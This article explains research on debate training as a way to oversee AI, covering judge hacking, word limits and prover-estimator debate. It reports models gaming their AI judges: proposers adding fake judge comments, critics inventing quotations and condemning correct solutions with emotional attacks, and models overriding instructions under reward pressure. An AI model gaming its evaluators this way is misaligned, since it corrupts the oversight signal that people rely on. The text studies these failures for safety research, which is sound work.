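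The researchers measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If the judge accepts *TP* correct answers and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong answers and *FN* correct ones, the coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its score is 0.58. A more lenient judge that accepts all 75 correct answers and 20 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%, only slightly lower, but a score of just 0.40. During training, the score fell steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one.

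The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Debate prevented this kind of hacking, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

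Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly should take longer to find exploits, so some of the delay may not be due to the critic. Slower learning doesn't explain the higher peak, which the researchers attribute to the judge staying reliable for longer.

In their preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn worked no better than no critic. This appears to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, where an ordinary critic was enough. The difference may come from the amount of optimisation. A proposer choosing among a few dozen solutions may never find one that beats an ordinary critic by deception, while a proposer in training can keep adapting until it finds one.

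#### One trick for many problems

Rewards on training and new problems stayed closer together when they came from a judge's verdicts than when they came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince and hack a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve maths problems correctly. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many problems, while each problem may need different mathematics.

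A model may need a long search to find its first successful trick for mimicking an honest argument, but if the trick works on every problem, the average effort per false answer becomes tiny. The effort needed to solve each new problem honestly does not fall in the same way.

The rewards also overrode the models' instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started low, but it soon stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak as before. When they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it did so early in training but had almost stopped by the end. The same training made the proposer more honest and the critic less honest, because it rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution.

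#### Attacks on correct solutions

Another reinforcement-learning experiment in 2026 used Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version the critic responded once to the proposer, and in another the proposer then replied and the critic responded a final time. Both versions made proposals on new maths problems more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on true answers did.

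However, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it sometimes said at first that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the same problem developed more slowly. The published results come from a single run of each set-up, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

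### Why the critics behaved differently

Both experiments found that a critic made proposals more accurate, but only one kept the judge reliable.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer in a longer version | Critic |
| Room for the proposer to improve | Substantial | Little, until the researchers restricted its reasoning |
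| Effect on the judge | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, so the researchers limited how much it could reason. If a proposer is usually right, there are few real errors to find, and a critic rewarded only for rejections can gain more by attacking correct solutions.

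But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini critic did much the same in early tests without a word limit. Its critiques grew longer, it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen unless developers restrict the players.

#### What the word limit does

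A word limit can help honest critics, even though it applies equally to dishonest ones, if false attacks lose more from being short. A critic can point out a wrong step in a calculation in one sentence, while a baseless attack may need length and repetition to persuade the judge.

Suppose that with 550 words, a critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of wrong solutions and 70% of correct ones. The judge then accepts 10% of wrong solutions and 30% of correct ones, so being right raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. Now suppose that with a limit of 100 words, the critic persuades the judge to reject only 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones. Being right then raises the chance of acceptance by 60 points, because the limit greatly weakens attacks on correct solutions but hardly affects attacks on wrong ones.

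But if an error takes 400 words to explain, a 100-word critique might expose it only 25% of the time. The judge would then accept 75% of solutions with such an error and 80% of correct ones, so the proposer would gain very little by avoiding it. The word limit makes errors harder to refute, especially the subtle or obfuscated ones that a weak judge most needs help with.

Even with short critiques, the critic could hack the judge to some extent. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable, with accuracy close to that of the normal judge without a reply. The replies also used capital letters and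 accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

### Whether it matters that the critic lies

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic can be allowed to lie, because developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer and the rest of the debate is useful only as a training signal. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty.

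A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects 70% of correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often. Many training methods reward an answer for scoring better than other answers to the same problem, so a judge that is harsh on all of them still gives a useful signal. This may be why the Qwen proposer kept improving while its judge got worse.

But the signal disappears if the critic's attacks succeed equally often against right and wrong solutions. The critic's reward doesn't prevent this, because the critic gains as much when the judge rejects a right solution as when it rejects a wrong one. So a protocol could improve proposals for a while, then stop working once the critic becomes good enough at deceiving the judge.

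Brown-Cohen and Kenton also see the critic's behaviour as a problem. They describe critiques full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw, and they worry that the limits needed to control this may also suppress valid criticism. They use debate mainly because rewarding bad behaviour in training could make a model misbehave more widely. In their experiment the same model played both critic and proposer, so rewarding it for lying as the critic might also make it misbehave as the proposer. The published measures of accuracy would not detect this. Separate models would reduce the risk but need twice the memory.

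A dishonest critic is a more direct problem if anyone relies on the debate after training, for example to decide whether to accept an answer. A critic that can get correct answers rejected makes the judge's verdict less useful.

Training a critic to be honest may be hard. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too hard to change. A critic that can identify the correct verdict, and is rewarded for leading the judge to it, may still have trouble convincing a weak judge.

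### A first test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to counter obfuscated arguments. The models debated questions about long stories. The prover divided each claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. Stronger models checked the final subclaims.

Training penalised the estimator by (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its stated probability and *y* is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An answer of 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 either way. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the story. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

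Guan and Hou conclude that the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or fell into uninformative play. Their measurements are better evidence of uninformative play than of exploitation. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover barely changed during training, with an average reward that stayed mostly negative. Larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also showed no clear learning.

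They say the results do not refute the theory, but they attribute them to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from those incentives. The experiment can't separate that explanation from the effects of small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards. It also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it did not test whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for. The players could not yet divide a claim into relevant parts, which they would need to do to hide a flaw in one of them.
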